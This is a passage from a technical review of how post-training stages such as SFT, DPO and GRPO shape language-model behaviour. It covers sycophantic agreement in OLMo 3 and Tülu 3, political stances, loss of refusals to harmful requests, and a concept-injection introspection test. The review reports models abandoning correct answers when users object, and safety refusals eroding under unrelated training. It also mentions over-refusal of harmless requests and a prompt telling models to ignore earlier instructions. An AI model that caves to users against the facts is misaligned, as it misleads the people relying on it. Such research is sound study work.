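where C is the sycophantic agreement rate of the teacher that wrote the chosen answers and R is the rate of the other teacher. They used a logarithm because DPO itself compares log-probabilities. A positive x means that the chosen answers came from the more sycophantic teacher. Across the students, x accounted for 76 percent of the variation in sycophantic agreement (R² = 0.76). The table shows some of the pairs, with x calculated from the published rates.

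| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | x | Student's rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 3.1 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 0.6B | 2.2 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.6 | 22.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | 0.5 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B | 0.2 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 4B | −0.2 | 24.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | −0.5 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.6 | 5.1 |
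| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 32B | −3.1 | 0.6 |

The first and last rows use the same two teachers with the labels reversed. The student's rate of sycophantic agreement started at 12.5 percent and reached 38.1 percent with the first labeling, but fell to 0.6 percent with the labels reversed. The cause must therefore involve which answers the training favors, not just what the answers contain. Reversal is not a practical remedy because it also lowered the student's MMLU accuracy from 56.3 to 39.3 percent. Much of that loss came from answers with no readable choice.

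The role of the teachers' sycophancy is less certain. Larger teachers differ from smaller ones in other ways too, such as writing longer answers, as Ettinger and colleagues note. The OLMo 2 pairs support the sycophancy explanation. OLMo 2 32B is less sycophantic than the 7B model, and the student's rate rose only when the smaller model wrote the chosen answers. But Qwen3 14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B, and preferring its answers still doubled the student's rate. The ratio predicts the results well overall, but some other difference between large and small models probably contributes. Each pair also had only one training run.

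The same method explains much of the contrast with Tülu 3. Blank and colleagues started from Tülu 3's own SFT checkpoint and kept its DPO prompts, but replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B. The rate rose from 11.4 to 27.0 percent, whereas the official DPO stage had lowered it to 7.0 percent. Both runs used the same checkpoint and prompts, so the difference must come from the answers. They could not calculate x for the official pairs because Tülu 3's data do not specify which model wrote each answer, so it is still unknown why those pairs lowered the rate.

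But when the user named a wrong answer, the same retraining lowered Tülu 3's rate from 71.4 to 59.7 percent. The kind of objection thus changed the direction of the effect for Tülu 3, although Blank and colleagues argue that it doesn't affect their conclusions, because models rank in roughly the same order for both kinds.

DPO can also increase sycophantic agreement without delta learning. Yao and colleagues found that OLMo 2 7B gave in to a bare objection more often after every post-training stage, including DPO. Ettinger and colleagues report that OLMo 2 7B's preference data came from a judging process like Tülu 3's.

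### The role of the rejected answers

Blank and colleagues tested whether imitating Qwen3 32B and the other preferred models could fully explain the increase in sycophantic agreement under DPO. They gave the SFT checkpoint further SFT on all the chosen answers in OLMo 3's preference data, without the rejected ones. The rate of sycophantic agreement rose to 21.3 percent, and this increase was less than half of the one DPO produced with the rejected answers included.

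They then tried six other methods that train on both preferred and rejected answers, and all six raised the rate, to between 32.4 and 44.5 percent, compared with 31.6 for the official DPO checkpoint. Two of these methods, ORPO and SimPO, don't use a reference model, so the effect doesn't depend on DPO's comparison with the SFT checkpoint. The highest figure is unreliable because nearly half of that model's second answers contained no readable choice.

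These results fit the earlier experiment by Ettinger and colleagues, in which OLMo 3's benchmark scores improved only when training contrasted Qwen3 32B's answers with weaker ones. That contrast may also have made the model more sycophantic.

### Why reading the data would not have revealed the cause

Only about 4 percent of OLMo 3's preference examples have more than one turn, so few could contain the behavior. Blank and colleagues searched these for corrections by the user and narrowed 2,453 possible matches to 11 that concerned facts. The model did not abandon a correct answer in any of the 11. The user usually asked it to add or update something, and the chosen and rejected answers both did this, but the chosen one did it better.

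The pairs might still have rewarded agreement more generally. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) argue that biased preference labels can teach a reward model to reward agreement, and that training then amplifies this. To check for this bias, Blank and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 rate how far each answer endorsed the user's view. Chosen and rejected answers scored almost the same. When only one answer endorsed the user's belief, it was the chosen answer 87.3 percent of the time if the belief was true and 10.6 percent of the time if it was false. A careful reader of these data might have predicted that DPO would make the model less sycophantic.

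Filtering the data did not help either. Blank and colleagues compared the internal activations of the SFT and DPO checkpoints on the test to find a direction associated with the change in behavior. They then removed the preference pairs whose chosen and rejected answers differed most along that direction. Removing as many as 60,000 pairs had little effect, whereas in earlier work on another unwanted behavior, removing 30,000 pairs this way had eliminated 63 percent of that behavior.

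Many of the Qwen pairs each seem to contribute a little to the behavior. Training on 10,000 random pairs raised the rate to only 14.3 percent, but 50,000 raised it to 27.3 percent and 75,000 to 31.1 percent, about the level of the official DPO checkpoint. Deleting tens of thousands of pairs therefore leaves enough to produce the behavior, unless the deleted pairs matter much more than the rest.

Other preference datasets can have different effects. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that selected parts of the older Tülu 2.5 preference data made several unrelated models more sycophantic. Blank and colleagues found that this selection method also worked on Tülu 2.5, but on OLMo 3's Qwen pairs the sycophancy rate was less than three points higher than with a random selection.

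Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, repeated part of the OLMo 3 investigation. Their judge model flagged less than 1 percent of the answers as sycophantic, and more of the flagged answers were rejected than chosen. Removing 30,000 pairs with an improved filter reduced sycophantic agreement only slightly. Changing the training itself worked better. During DPO, they penalized the model when its preference for the chosen answer depended on an internal direction for sycophancy, calculated from the SFT checkpoint. With the best version of this penalty, sycophantic agreement stayed near its SFT level and the model kept nearly all of DPO's benchmark gains.

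The penalty also worked on OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B. Blank and colleagues trained only students with 7 or 8 billion weights, so it is unclear whether the teachers' rates predict the outcome as well in larger models.

### What each step required

The table shows which materials the main steps needed.

| Step | SFT checkpoint | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the change at DPO | Yes, for testing | No |
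| Training on each part of the data | Yes, as the starting point | Yes, with the source of each pair |
| Changing the teachers | Yes, as the starting point | Prompts only |
| Reversing the labels | Yes, as the starting point | Prompts and the names of the teachers |
| Searching for examples of the behavior | No | Yes |
| Filtering | Yes, for the direction and for retraining | Yes |

The checkpoints were enough to locate the change but not to explain it, and a researcher who searched only the data would have found nothing suspicious. The researchers also needed the teachers' names and access to their weights to measure how often each teacher gave in.

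### Other kinds of sycophancy

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the same two model families and concluded that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. They used three benchmarks, on which higher scores mean more sycophancy. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question as the user's objections grow more elaborate. The Perez test measures agreement with a user's stated opinions. ELEPHANT measures behavior such as excessive validation in advice on personal problems.

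| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

SycEval most closely resembles the test that Blank and colleagues used, and it also shows sycophantic agreement rising at DPO for OLMo 3 and falling for Tülu 3. But the rise for OLMo 3 was only 3.3 points, compared with 19 in their test. This may be because SycEval's objections include explanations and citations, and the SFT checkpoint already gave in to them 60 percent of the time.

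Results on the other benchmarks depend heavily on the kind of sycophancy. DPO made Tülu 3 less likely to abandon a correct answer but more likely to agree with an opinion. For OLMo 3, the largest increase in agreement with opinions came during RLVR, a stage that barely changed the rate Blank and colleagues measured. Similarly, Yao and colleagues found that every base model they tested already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and more weight if a professor had made it, whereas giving in to a bare objection during a conversation mostly appeared after post-training.

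Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data. They found an internal direction associated with sycophancy in each final model and measured how strongly the training examples activated it. SFT and preference examples scored about the same on average, but OLMo 3 was trained on roughly 17 times as many examples in SFT, so they inferred that SFT exposed it to more sycophancy. This comparison may not capture the effect of preference training. If a model learns from the difference between chosen and rejected answers, the gap between their scores matters more than the average score. In the same analysis, chosen answers scored higher than rejected ones in every family tested.

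## Values and refusals: how an earlier stage shapes the effect of a later one

DPO made OLMo 3 more sycophantic and Tülu 3 less so, and much of that difference came from the answer pairs. The starting checkpoint can also affect the result. Researchers who train the models themselves can measure this effect by holding one stage fixed and changing another. Two studies have done this with opinions on contested public questions, and a third with refusals of harmful requests.

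### How SFT sets a model's stances

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, asked at which stage a model acquires its stance on subjects such as immigration or abortion. They chose 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, from a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries. The model answers each question five times. GPT-4o then estimates the probability that each answer supports the topic, opposes it or stays neutral. Averaging these estimates over a topic gives the model's share of each stance, v(s), and the three shares add up to 1. The change during a stage is

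M(s) = v(s) after the stage − v(s) before it

Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgments by hand and agreed with 92 percent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o for about 93 percent of 25,000 answers, so the results probably don't depend on the choice of judge.

The team fine-tuned four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, each with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, on one of two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, while Alpaca contains instructions and answers written by text-davinci-003. Fine-tuning the 3B Llama model on WildChat raised the neutral share of its answers about immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the change in the first 9 percent of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15.

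These changes match the stances in the data. GPT-4o classified 72.3 percent of the relevant WildChat examples as neutral and 67 percent of the Alpaca ones as supportive. But in a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62 percent resembled refusals and 38 percent gave a balanced answer. The model may therefore have learned to avoid taking sides, as GPT-3.5 tends to, rather than to express a moderate view.

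### Ordinary preference data

Bhatia and colleagues then ran preference training from these SFT checkpoints with DPO, SimPO (which has no reference model) and PPO (a common RLHF algorithm). They used the popular datasets UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs each. They concluded that this training rarely changes the stances that SFT set. The table shows M for the supportive and neutral shares after training on UltraFeedback.

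| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Abortion | Neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | Support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Immigration | Neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change action | Support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Climate change action | Neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal, but that fits the results for abortion better than those for climate change. SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27, well above the 0.15 by which Alpaca raised support for immigration during SFT. The neutral share also fell in all nine combinations of topic and method, so preference training seems to have made the models somewhat more likely to take a side.

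The team explains the mostly small changes by the lack of what they call a value gap between chosen and rejected answers. They measure the gap as the distance between the stances of the two answers:

g = √( Σ (cₛ − rₛ)² )

Here cₛ and rₛ are the probabilities that the chosen and rejected answers take stance s. If both answers have the same probabilities of being neutral, supportive or opposed, g is 0. If one fully supports the topic and the other fully opposes it, g is √2, or about 1.41. In both datasets, g was very small for most pairs. The answers differed mainly in length, tone and style, so they provided little training signal for favoring one stance over another.

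For models trained this way, an SFT checkpoint would already show most of the final stance on abortion. An outsider with only the base and final models might attribute that stance to the political preferences of the people or models that compared answers. The SFT checkpoint would be evidence that it came mostly from the example answers. On climate change, the outsider would need to test both the SFT and final checkpoints, because a sizable part of the change could have come during preference training.

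### Pairs with opposite stances

Small changes on ordinary data could also mean that preference training is poor at changing a model's stance. To test this, the team created pairs with a wide value gap. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B wrote two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one for a position and one against it. The team labeled the supportive answer as chosen in one version of the dataset and reversed the labels in the other.

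The table shows how much DPO raised the share of whichever stance the pairs favored. Both models had been through SFT on WildChat.

| Topic | Llama 3 3B, support chosen | Llama 3 3B, opposition chosen | Qwen3 4B, support chosen | Qwen3 4B, opposition chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.84 | +0.90 | +0.85 | +0.62 |
| Immigration | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.16 |
| Climate change action | +0.44 | +0.57 | +0.37 | +0.08 |

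DPO can therefore overturn a stance that SFT has set. Bhatia and colleagues also say that DPO strengthens a stance the model already leans toward more easily than it creates a new one. The Qwen3 results fit this well. When the pairs favored opposition to climate action, the model's support fell by 0.37, but most of the shift was to neutral answers, and opposition rose by only 0.08. The Llama results fit less well, since the model moved further toward opposition than toward support on two of the three topics. On climate change, this may be because support was already fairly common and had less room to rise.

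PPO and SimPO changed the 3B Llama model much less than DPO did. When the pairs favored support for immigration, PPO left the model's support unchanged and SimPO raised it by 0.15. The team attributes PPO's result to the KL penalty, and found that a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. But they also gave DPO a learning rate 20 times as high as the one they used for the other two methods. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. In another set of runs, where the pairs favored opposition, PPO raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54, compared with 0.31 for DPO.

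With the SFT checkpoint from these experiments, researchers could have measured the model's stance before DPO and seen that DPO caused most of the final stance. They couldn't have used it to predict the direction of DPO's effect, because the same checkpoint led to opposite results under the two labelings.

### Five paths through the same opinions

Bhatia and colleagues always ran preference training straight after SFT. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, also varied the number and order of the stages. Besides SFT and DPO, they used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and training favors those that score above the group's average. They compared five paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both DPO and GRPO in either order.

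The training data came from American opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center. For the main experiments, the team selected 200 questions on which the most common answers of Democrats and Republicans fell on opposite sides of the scale. They used half for training, with 25 rewordings of each, and varied the share of examples that gave the Democratic answer from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. They measured the model's leaning as

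A = D / (D + R)

where D and R are the numbers of its answers that match the Democratic and Republican majorities. A score of 0.5 means no leaning. If 70 percent of the training answers are Democratic and A is 0.85, training has amplified the imbalance by 15 points.

The last stage in each path used an uneven mixture of Democratic and Republican answers, and any earlier stages used equal numbers of each. The table shows the average amplification, in points, for the questions covered in training. The highest possible average is 25, because A is always between 0 and 1.

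| Path | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.8 | 14.6 | 16.8 |
| SFT, DPO | 17.9 | 17.3 | 16.1 |
| SFT, GRPO | 11.4 | 1.9 | 13.1 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 0.2 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 17.3 | 17.6 | 8.1 |

Liu and colleagues infer from the last two rows that the order of DPO and GRPO matters. For Llama, amplification was 17.3 points with DPO last and 0.2 with GRPO last. But swapping the order also changed which method trained on the uneven data, so either change could explain the difference.

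The third and fourth rows are a better test because they differ only in whether a balanced DPO stage came before GRPO on the same uneven data. Adding the DPO stage lowered amplification from 11.4 to 0.2 points in Llama and from 13.1 to 4.0 in OLMo 2, but raised it from 1.9 to 6.1 in Qwen3. The team repeated the experiment with opinions that divide people by education and by religion, and each model's change went in the same direction as before. The effect of GRPO therefore depended on whether DPO came first, and how it depended on this differed between models.

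Yet the balanced DPO stage had barely changed the models' leanings. Llama's score rose from 0.51 after SFT to 0.53 after DPO, and OLMo 2's rose from 0.47 to 0.49. A researcher who compared the two checkpoints on this score alone would have concluded that DPO did almost nothing.

DPO had made the models more certain, however. Liu and colleagues measured confidence on a scale from 0, when all options are equally likely, to 1, when the model gives all the probability to one. Averaged over the three models, confidence on party questions was below 0.25 after balanced SFT and about 0.7 after balanced DPO. This matters for GRPO because it judges each answer against the others in its group. If an answer scores r, its advantage is

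a = (r − mean score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

When all the answers in a group score the same, none has an advantage and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If a model chooses the first of two options 60 percent of the time, all eight answers in a group will agree about 2 percent of the time. If it chooses the first option 95 percent of the time, they will agree about 66 percent of the time. A more confident model would therefore learn less from the same GRPO data. This could explain the results for Llama and OLMo 2, but not why a preceding DPO stage strengthened GRPO's effect in Qwen3.

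An outsider with the SFT checkpoint could tell that these models had no strong partisan leaning before the later stages. To understand GRPO's effect, they would also need the DPO checkpoint, and would have to measure the probabilities of its answers as well as the answers themselves. The base models wouldn't help, because they chose the first option for at least 95 percent of the questions in nearly every test, regardless of its content. The team therefore didn't treat their answers as opinions. Adding up the changes from each stage would require a meaningful base score, which this test can't provide.

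The ranking of the paths also depends on how the team scored the answers. When they compared each model's full set of probabilities with the survey distributions, amplification was lower on every path and dropped most for SFT. Training the models to reason before answering largely removed the amplification, although their leanings still followed the mixture. These results come from models that picked a numbered option and may not hold in open conversation.

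### Trying to undo a leaning

Liu and colleagues tested whether balanced data could correct an unwanted political leaning in 11 Llama checkpoints, whose agreement with Democrats after SFT ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of SFT could bring every checkpoint to 0.5 with a mixture between 40 and 60 percent Democratic. DPO on balanced data left them close to where they had started. The strongly partisan checkpoints needed DPO data with a clear majority of answers from the other party to reach 0.5.

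So the same DPO stage could produce a Democratic-leaning model or a Republican-leaning one, depending on the SFT checkpoint. In this case, an outsider with that checkpoint would have had most of the information they needed. Without it, they would have seen only balanced preference data and a partisan final model, and might have looked for a hidden bias in the preference pairs.

Leanings were hardest to remove on the paths with both DPO and GRPO. When GRPO came last, no mixture in the last stage could restore balance for 4 of the 11 Llama checkpoints, 5 of the Qwen3 checkpoints and 8 of the OLMo 2 checkpoints. When DPO came last, the numbers were 3, 7 and 0, so which order was worse depended on the model. The longer paths also included more partisan training, because every stage before the last used the starting checkpoint's own mixture. Some of the resistance may come from that extra training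 rather than from the combination of methods.

### Similar leanings with different histories

Liu and colleagues also tested whether models with similar final leanings were equally stable. In one test, they prompted the model to ignore its earlier instructions and give the other party's answer. In another, they partly reversed the weight changes from the last stage. The flip rate is the share of answers that switched from the favored party's position to the other party's. The table gives the rates for Llama models trained in two stages that ended with a Democratic leaning.

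| Leaning after SFT | Flip rate with the prompt | Flip rate with the last stage partly reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 13% |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% |

The last column is as expected, since weakening the last stage lets an earlier Republican leaning return. More surprisingly, prompts most easily changed the positions of models that had been neutral after SFT and hardly moved those that had switched parties. Among models that ended up Republican, those that had been neutral after SFT were again the easiest to sway, at 10 percent, but the differences were smaller.

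A model's training history also affected how strongly it passed its leanings on to other models. The team chose teacher models with similar leanings from each training path and had them answer ordinary questions, including school mathematics problems. Student models trained on these answers picked up the teachers' leanings in every case, most strongly from teachers trained with SFT and GRPO and least from those trained with SFT and DPO. Testing only the teachers' opinions would not have revealed this difference.

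### Six branches that look alike after SFT

In these opinion experiments, the differences arose during post-training. They can also begin earlier. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, took a version of OLMo 2 1B that had trained on about 49 billion tokens and continued its pretraining in six separate branches. Each branch trained on 500 million more tokens, about 1 percent of what the model had already processed. The text in these last tokens was the only difference between the branches:

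- educational web pages
- web pages selected with a different filter
- discussions of values and of how AI models should behave
- harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and critiques of them
- web pages about mathematics
- synthetic educational text

Every branch then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. After SFT, the branch with harmful requests and critiques (the safety branch) refused 88.2 percent of harmful test prompts, and the branch with educational web pages (the web branch) refused 89.5 percent. The two also scored within about a point of each other on instruction-following and general ability.

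The team next gave every branch the same DPO training on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They also trained the web and safety branches separately with GRPO on two kinds of arithmetic problem. None of this training was about safety, but all of it reduced refusals. The table shows the drop in refusal rate in percentage points, averaged over three training runs.

| Training after SFT | Refusal test | Web branch | Safety branch | Difference |
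|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| DPO | BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| DPO | XSTest | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| DPO | Average of the three | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |
| GRPO, greatest common divisors | Average of the three | 16.9 | 6.1 | 10.8 |
| GRPO, reaching a target number | Average of the three | 18.2 | 10.5 | 7.7 |

Both branches learned the arithmetic about equally well. On greatest common divisors, for example, the web branch reached 59.4 percent accuracy and the safety branch 58.7. In a check of one run, DPO also changed the weights of the two branches by almost the same amount. Learning less therefore doesn't explain why the safety branch kept its refusals.

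The position of the safety text also mattered. The team trained two more branches on the same safety text and web pages in opposite orders. DPO reduced refusals by an average of 20.9 points when the safety text came last and 35.9 points when the web pages came last.

It is less clear what in the safety text made the difference. The discussions of values and AI behavior contained more explicit refusals but gave no consistent protection, so the model probably wasn't just copying refusal phrases. The synthetic educational text gave some protection, and after DPO that branch's refusal rate wasn't significantly different from the safety branch's. Protection may therefore not require text about safety.

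### How far the refusal result extends

The branches were similar after SFT but probably did not match exactly. None of the other five differed significantly from the safety branch, but each branch had only three runs, so these tests could easily miss a small difference. Three of the five p-values were between 0.069 and 0.083. A joint test of all six branches gave F = 3.3, slightly above the usual 5 percent threshold of about 3.1 for this number of runs. Any initial difference matters little for the main comparison, because the safety branch started slightly behind the web branch and finished ahead.

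Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia 1B, a model from another family. DPO reduced refusals by 25.3 points in the web branch and 10.5 in the safety branch. The branches' refusal rates were less well matched after SFT, at 84.3 and 79.6 percent, so the replication is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

The advantage also shrank when the 500 million tokens came later in pretraining. It was 9.1 points at 49 billion tokens. At 504 billion it was 3.0, but it varied so much between runs that it may have been zero. At 4 trillion, close to a fully pretrained model, it was about 0.5. Shortening the last phase at the 49-billion-token point also reduced the advantage, which almost disappeared when the phase was only 5 million tokens long. A brief change at the end of a modern pretraining run may therefore have little effect of this kind. But midtraining can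 be much longer. OLMo 3's midtraining was nearly 2 percent as long as its pretraining, a larger share than Lu and colleagues tested, although it mixed many kinds of text.

Keeping more refusals did not clearly make the model safer. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and a separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were. The main refusal test checked for phrases such as "I cannot" near the start of an answer. A classifier that assessed the whole answer showed a similar advantage in refusals for the safety branch, so that result doesn't depend on those phrases.

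### Dividing a change between stages

After DPO, the safety branch refused roughly 64 percent of harmful prompts and the web branch 57 percent. The safety branch's refusal rate had been 1.3 points lower than the web branch's after SFT and was 6.9 points higher after DPO, a change of 8.2 points. Both branches had the same DPO training and differed only in pretraining, yet adding up the changes by stage assigns the safety branch's whole advantage to DPO.

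More generally, let a and b be two checkpoints, let T(a) and T(b) be the models that the same later stage produces from them, and let r be the rate of some behavior. It is possible that

r(a) = r(b), but r(T(a)) − r(a) ≠ r(T(b)) − r(b)

Within each lineage, the changes from the stages still add up to the total change. But the change from a stage in one lineage doesn't predict the change from that stage in another, even if the behavior was equally common in both beforehand. A researcher also can't reorder the stages and expect each to contribute the same amount.

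This also complicates the question of which stage introduced a behavior. The safety branch's advantage was caused by the text at the end of pretraining but was first measurable after DPO, and it would not have appeared without both. With an SFT checkpoint from each branch, researchers could have seen that the refusals were lost later, but could not have predicted that one branch would lose more. To find that out, they would have had to train both checkpoints further or know what text came last in each branch's pretraining. Lu and colleagues recommend that developers report that text alongside a model's test scores.

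Tülu 3's safety score fell during DPO, but another SFT checkpoint with the same starting score might lose more or less when trained on the same preference pairs. Tülu 3 is built on Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether the last phase of pretraining made refusals easier or harder to remove.

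## Rerunning a missing stage: Gemma 3 and OLMo 3.1

Lu and colleagues could follow refusals through every stage because they had trained the models themselves. Outsiders who lack a checkpoint can sometimes do something similar by running a stage like the missing one on the nearest public model. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this on two model families in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. For OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, they could check their reruns against the official stage because the SFT and DPO checkpoints are public. They couldn't do this for Gemma 3 27B because only its base and final models are public.

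### A test with injected concepts

At each layer, a model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token in a text. To build a vector for a concept such as bread, Macar and colleagues recorded the activations at one layer for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. They then added this vector to the activations at the same layer while the model answered a different prompt. In that prompt, they told the model that a researcher was injecting "thoughts" in half of the trials, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the test in 2025. Two versions of Claude reported an injected thought and correctly named the concept in about 20 percent of trials, with almost no false alarms.

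A model that always says yes would detect every injection, so the score subtracts the false alarms:

score = (share of yes answers with an injection) − (share of yes answers without one)

The score is 0 if the model says yes equally often with and without an injection, and negative if it says yes more often without one. Incoherent answers may partly explain a negative score, because strong injections can cause them and the judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, counted them as a no.

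### What changed at DPO

OLMo 3.1's base model and SFT checkpoint often reported detecting an injected thought whether or not there was one. After DPO, false alarms fell to almost zero and the model still reported some real injections. At the layer and strength that Macar and colleagues used for their comparisons, the score was −11.5 points after SFT and +9.8 after DPO. Since the DPO checkpoint had almost no false alarms, its score means it detected only about one injection in ten.

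Much of the improvement may therefore come from the model answering yes less often. After SFT, the detection rate was 11.5 points below the false-alarm rate. If that false-alarm rate was above roughly 21 percent, the SFT checkpoint detected more injections than the DPO checkpoint, and the whole gain came from fewer false alarms.

*Introspection or entropy?*, a critique covering 14 open models, found that injecting a concept also pushed models toward answering yes to factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, on average about as much as on the detection question. It attributes this to injections making a model less confident in whatever answer it already favored. If so, DPO could have raised OLMo's score by giving the model a firm default answer of no, which injections then weaken, without adding any ability to detect them.

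Macar and colleagues argue that a general push toward yes can't easily explain their results, but a loss of confidence is a different explanation. A reply to the critique points out that the critique's injections stayed active while the model answered, which could have favored certain words. In the reply's own experiments, a model could still name the concept after the injection was switched off. This dispute is about what DPO changed, and either way the score first became positive at DPO.

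### Reruns from the SFT checkpoint

The official checkpoints can't show which part of the DPO stage mattered. To find out, Macar and colleagues retrained the SFT checkpoint in several ways on 5,000 random pairs from Ai2's published preference data, about 2 percent of the number used for the 7B Instruct model. They used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. The last column of the table shows how often the model both reported an injection and named the concept.

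| Training | Score | Reported and named (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Official SFT checkpoint | −11.5 ± 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Official DPO checkpoint | +9.8 ± 0.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 ± 1.6 | 7.0 |
| DPO without a reference model | +12.8 ± 2.1 | 5.8 |
| Another contrastive method, with a KL penalty | +14.3 ± 1.6 | 6.8 |
| DPO with shuffled labels | +0.6 ± 2.8 | 3.6 |
| DPO with reversed labels | −21.8 ± 3.2 | 1.0 |
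| SFT on the chosen answers | −13.5 ± 3.6 | 4.6 |
| SFT on the chosen answers, with a KL penalty | −15.6 ± 3.6 | 4.8 |
| SFT on the rejected answers | −16.2 ± 3.6 | 4.6 |
| DPO on the base model, without SFT | +8.4 ± 1.4 | 2.4 |

SFT on the chosen answers barely changed the score, so training on those answers alone can't explain the effect of DPO. Adding a KL penalty to SFT didn't help either, which means that staying close to the starting model isn't enough. The effect also doesn't depend on the reference model or on DPO's exact formula, since the other contrastive method worked equally well. That method rewards the model for making the chosen answer more probable per token than the rejected one, up to a fixed margin. As with OLMo 3's sycophantic agreement, the contrast between the two answers seems to matter most.

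The runs with altered labels show that the result depends on which answer the training favors. Shuffling the labels swapped the chosen and rejected answers at random in about half of the pairs, and the resulting model could not detect whether an injection was present. Its score was still 12 points higher than the SFT checkpoint's −11.5, nearly half of the 26 points gained with the correct labels. Some of the improvement therefore doesn't require consistent preferences, although a clearly positive score apparently does.

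Running DPO directly on the base model gave +8.4, so the model doesn't need SFT first. This result doesn't show what happens when DPO is skipped, and Macar and colleagues report no run that went straight from SFT to RLVR.

They also tested whether one kind of preference data caused the effect. The pairs fall into eight domains, including mathematics, code and safety. Leaving out any one domain still gave a score between +8.3 and +14.2, so no single domain is necessary. Training on one domain alone gave scores from +3.8, for safety, to +14.9, for multilingual prompts. Even pairs about mathematics raised the score to +7.8. Searching Ai2's data for conversations about a model's inner states would therefore probably have missed the cause.

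The last column of the table would have led to a different conclusion, because by that measure SFT on the chosen answers (4.6 percent) did better than official DPO (3.5 percent). But that measure doesn't subtract false alarms, so a model that says yes readily has more chances to name the right concept.

### The same method without the checkpoints

Gemma 3 27B's base model scored −2.7 and its final model +38.2. The base model claimed to detect a thought in about 42 percent of trials without an injection, while the final model had no false alarms. The prompt format also differed, with the base model getting plain text labeled "User" and "Assistant". But the final model still detected injections without false alarms with plain-text prompts, so formatting can't explain the whole difference.

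Post-training therefore produced the behavior in Gemma, but without an SFT checkpoint it's impossible to tell from the scores which stage was responsible. Macar and colleagues ran DPO on Gemma's base model, again with 5,000 of Ai2's pairs. They tried several values of β, the strength setting in the DPO formula.

| β | OLMo 3.1, from SFT | Gemma 3, from base |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | – | +4.6 |
| 0.01 | +5.8 | +3.2 |
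| 0.1 | +14.4 | −4.9 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | – |

The best Gemma rerun reached +4.6, far below the official model's score. Macar and colleagues concluded that Google's full recipe includes stages or data they can't replicate.

The table also shows why a failed rerun is weak evidence, because the result can depend on β. With β = 0.5, OLMo still can't tell whether an injection is present after DPO, but with 0.1 DPO works well. Using 0.1 for both models would have suggested that DPO makes Gemma slightly worse.

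### What the Gemma rerun can establish

The successful reruns show that DPO can give Gemma's base model some ability to distinguish trials with and without an injection, but not that preference training did this in Google's own model. Google may have used DPO, another preference method or neither at the point where the behavior appeared, and several kinds of training might produce it. The controls that count against SFT as the cause all used OLMo. Macar and colleagues report no comparable SFT run from Gemma's base model, and Google's example answers could have had a different effect from Ai2's.

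Nor can the rerun measure how much preference training contributed. In the earlier notation, with R for the score after the rerun,

R − B = 4.6 − (−2.7) = 7.3
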